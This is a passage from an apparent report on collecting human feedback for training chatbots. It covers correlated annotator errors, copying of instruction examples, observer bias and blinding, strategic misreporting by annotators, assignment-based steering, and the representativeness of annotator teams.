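independent ratings. With no correlation, 100 annotators count as 100. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about nine, and a thousand annotators count as just under ten. The number can never exceed 1/c. The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for majority votes.

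Knowing how their feedback will be used can therefore make individual annotators more accurate but the average of a large group less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uninformed annotators score answers with a typical error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.02 between their errors, while informed annotators have a typical error of 1.5 points but a correlation of 0.2 because they all had the same briefing. The informed group's average is more precise with up to five annotators per answer, and the uninformed group's is more precise with six or more. With 100 annotators, the typical error of the average is 0.68 points for the informed group and 0.35 for the uninformed one.

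On this calculation, a briefing would often be worth it, because few developers would buy a hundred ratings of one answer. But a reward model learns from all the answers together. If all the briefed annotators slightly overrate answers with numbered steps, the reward model will learn the same bias from thousands of answers, even if only one person rated each.

The formula also omits any error that has the same size and direction for every annotator. If a briefing leads all annotators to rate friendly answers half a point too high, the average rating of those answers will be too high by the same amount, however many people take part. Annotators' knowledge can cause either problem through shared instructions, guesses about what the developer hopes to find, or deliberate attempts to influence the model.

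### Copying the examples

The most ordinary of these routes is a good set of instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 collections of test questions that crowdworkers had written by following instructions with examples. On average, the most common wording in each set of instructions appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the questions crowdworkers wrote. In one collection, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did 59% of the collected questions.

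Parmar and colleagues think it unlikely that the tasks themselves call for such wording, partly because the most common wording differed between collections with similar aims, and in each it was close to the wording of that collection's instructions. The usual wording also became much less common when they had people write questions for two of the tasks without any examples.

The repetition affected the models too. When the researchers trained a small language model only on questions with the common wording, it scored 55.9 out of 100 on new questions of that kind and 42.2 on others. Training on the full collections reduced the gap to 4 points, and a larger model had a gap of 1.4 points. A developer who tested only on questions with the common wording would have overestimated the model's ability.

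These annotators were writing, and it is easier to copy the form of an example when writing than when rating. Still, something similar could happen with ratings. If the better answer in every example happens to be longer, annotators may conclude that the developer wants longer answers.

Leaving out the examples would sacrifice their benefits, because they helped people find surgical instruments and recognise lazy reviewing. Adding more is not a reliable remedy either. In five collections whose instructions had relatively many examples, the common wording appeared even more often in the crowdworkers' writing than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a large and varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. Everyone would still learn the task, but a misleading example would affect only the people who saw it.

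### Leaning toward the hoped-for answer

Annotators may also give the answer they think the developer wants. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess the client's view of an item instead of giving their own, because a wrong guess could cost them their pay.

Medical researchers have measured a related effect. In some clinical trials, two people assess the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one, called a blinded assessor, who doesn't. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

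Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the assessors using odds ratios. Suppose 100 patients get a new treatment and 100 get the old one, and a blinded assessor finds 40 unhealed wounds in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. Anything below 1 favours the new treatment. If an assessor who knows the treatments finds only 30 unhealed wounds in the first group and still finds 50 in the second, the odds ratio falls to 0.43. That is about 36% lower, which matches the average exaggeration they found. The margin of error is wide, from 4% to 57%.

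The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying only about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, but a small surplus went one way. The same problem could go unnoticed in an annotation project. If annotators know which chatbot is new and that moves 3 of every 100 verdicts toward it, it will beat an equally good chatbot 53 to 47. With 2,000 comparisons, that difference would be statistically significant.

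Later work suggests a smaller effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies covering 83 trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found an average exaggeration of 14%. Studies that compare blinded trials with separate unblinded ones are less consistent. The one that adjusted for other differences between the trials found no effect, although Pitre and colleagues had very little confidence in that estimate. Comparing two assessments within the same trial is the stronger method because it removes most of those other differences.

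The analogy with annotation is only partial. Clinicians in a trial may have invested years in a treatment, while a crowdworker probably doesn't care which chatbot wins but may care a great deal about having the work accepted. Bias also matters less in a trial when an assessor is equally generous to both groups, because the trial measures the difference between them. Ratings that train a model have no such protection, and general generosity would affect the standards the model learns. The assessors who knew the treatments did find 18% fewer failures in the comparison groups, as well as 35% fewer in the groups with the new treatment.

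The most important difference is that blinding hides which treatment a patient received, but assessors can still know what the trial is for, what counts as a healed wound, and why the result matters. The trials are therefore evidence against telling annotators which system produced an answer, but only very weak evidence against telling them who will use the system. A developer can explain that the answers are for worried parents and still remove the chatbots' names, put the answers in random order, and withhold which version the company hopes to release.

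Blinding is practical even in difficult conditions. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that researchers had blinded the assessors in 44 of 52 trials, including all 18 that relied on assessors' ratings, though five of those 18 didn't explain how they maintained the blinding. But a patient can reveal the treatment by mentioning a therapist, and experienced annotators may likewise learn to recognise a chatbot by its style. Asking annotators at the end to guess which system wrote each answer would show whether the blinding had worked.

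### Misreporting to steer the model

Some annotators may misreport their judgments to make the model behave the way they want. In the earlier example with five annotators, two of them could change the winner by pretending to dislike an answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls annotators strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their judgments.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a developer could guard against annotators who misreport their preferences. In its model, each of k annotators values a chatbot's behaviour differently and wants the finished chatbot to suit them. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average value. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a chatbot they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others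 do.

Neither of the two existing methods they examined is strategyproof, and they prove that a single dishonest annotator can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, an annotator who disagrees with everyone else gains a large influence over the whole chatbot by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof treats each possible behaviour as a candidate in an election and the training method as the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always pick the same voter's favourite or always choose between the same two candidates.

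Either kind of rule can go badly wrong. Suppose there are ten annotators and the first one's preference always decides the outcome. The first annotator values behaviour A at 1 and behaviour B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The outcome is A, with an average value of 0.1, although B would have averaged 0.999. A rule that always chooses between the same two behaviours fails when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

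The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't predict how often annotators will lie. With extra assumptions, the researchers can reduce the incentive to lie by estimating each annotator's preferences separately and using the median instead of the average. Suppose five annotators would give brevity a weight of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last annotator claims a weight of 50, the average jumps to 12, but the median stays at 3. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, which leaves annotators a small incentive to misreport. It assumes, among other things, that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behaviour without affecting the others.

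Following the median can mean ignoring a large benefit to a minority of users. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant loses 1 point for 80% of users and gains 10 for the rest. The average effect is positive, but the median is −1, so a chatbot that follows the median would never mention the grant. The method also needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate their preferences, which are easier to get from a small, permanent team than from a crowd whose members each make only a few.

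Simpler precautions limit what any one annotator can do. A developer can cap the number of items per annotator, assign items at random, and tell annotators what their feedback is for but not exactly how the algorithm combines it. Withholding that detail is hard to justify if annotators are supposed to have authority over the system, since voters are normally entitled to know the rules for counting votes.

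### Steering by choosing who judges what

The developer can also influence the result, even if every annotator is honest and knows nothing about the algorithm. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that the developer can do this just by choosing who judges which item. If one annotator tends to be strict about health and another about politics, giving each the topic they are strict about produces more "unsafe" labels than swapping the topics, even though each person does the same amount of work.

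They tested this with 104 people's existing judgments of chatbot safety. A program used each person's past judgments to predict who would call a new answer unsafe, then assigned three answers to each person and three people to each answer, keeping the required mix of genders. In one version, a model trained on these assignments flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past judgments. In another version, with a different selection of answers, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a separate test with ratings of danger in traffic videos, the researchers could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

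This complicates the advice to send hard items to experts, because a developer who chooses the expert for each item has the same power and may use it unintentionally. A manager who sends disputed medical answers to the physician known for being sensible may be choosing the one who agrees with the manager. In the video test, researchers could steer the model less when some of the assignments were fixed in advance by a rule that ignored past judgments. A developer could do the same by first deciding which items need a physician and then picking the physician at random.

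### Who a small team leaves out

Long briefings, weekly meetings and expert pay are easier to provide for a small team, but a small team is more likely to lack views or experiences found among users. If a tenth of a chatbot's users share some view or experience, a random team of eight has a 43% chance of including none of them. For a team of 40, about the size of the one that trained InstructGPT, the chance is 1.5%. Real teams aren't random samples, so the gaps can be larger. The eight people who discussed political comments for ten weeks apparently included nobody who identified with the centre or the right.

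*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a reward model has to generalise from the annotators it learned from to a broader population of users. More labels from the same eight people will make the model better at predicting their judgements, but provide little information about anyone else's.

The loss matters little when paediatricians judge the dose of a fever medicine, but judgments of what is offensive can depend on who takes part. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which altering the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

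Splitting the work into dimensions, as Coyne recommends, limits the loss, because only the questions of fact need to go to the small informed team. The broad pool that judges the rest also needs a short briefing that people can follow on a phone. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which makes most annotation tasks unusable for them. A long training video and a complicated desktop tool would better inform the people who could use them, but would exclude many others.

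### Disagreement worth keeping

Munir and colleagues also question whether developers should aim for agreement among annotators at all. They reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on computing, language and society, and argue that majority voting shuts out minorities' views on subjective questions such as toxicity. They also argue that developers can raise their scores on measures like kappa by removing the annotators who disagree. A label that looks careless may be the only sign that a comment insults a group to which most annotators don't belong.

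The argument is persuasive for questions about community views but weaker for questions of fact. Someone who says that a six-week-old baby with a high fever can safely stay at home is making an error rather than offering a perspective. Munir and colleagues grouped the papers by theme and interpreted them, so their review can't show how often disagreement is informative and how often it is noise.

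*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may disagree because they have no settled preference and make up an answer on the spot. Preserving such answers as minority opinions would give weight to views that nobody holds. Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps to distinguish made-up answers from settled preferences. But people can also misunderstand a question the same way twice, so the developer should ask some of them for their reasons too.

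A briefing can also increase disagreement for a good reason. Annotators who learn who will use a chatbot may notice a conflict between a parent's wish for reassurance and a baby's safety. A developer who keeps each person's label and a record of what that person was told, rather than only the majority verdict, can later check whether the briefing removed mistakes or only removed differences between annotators.
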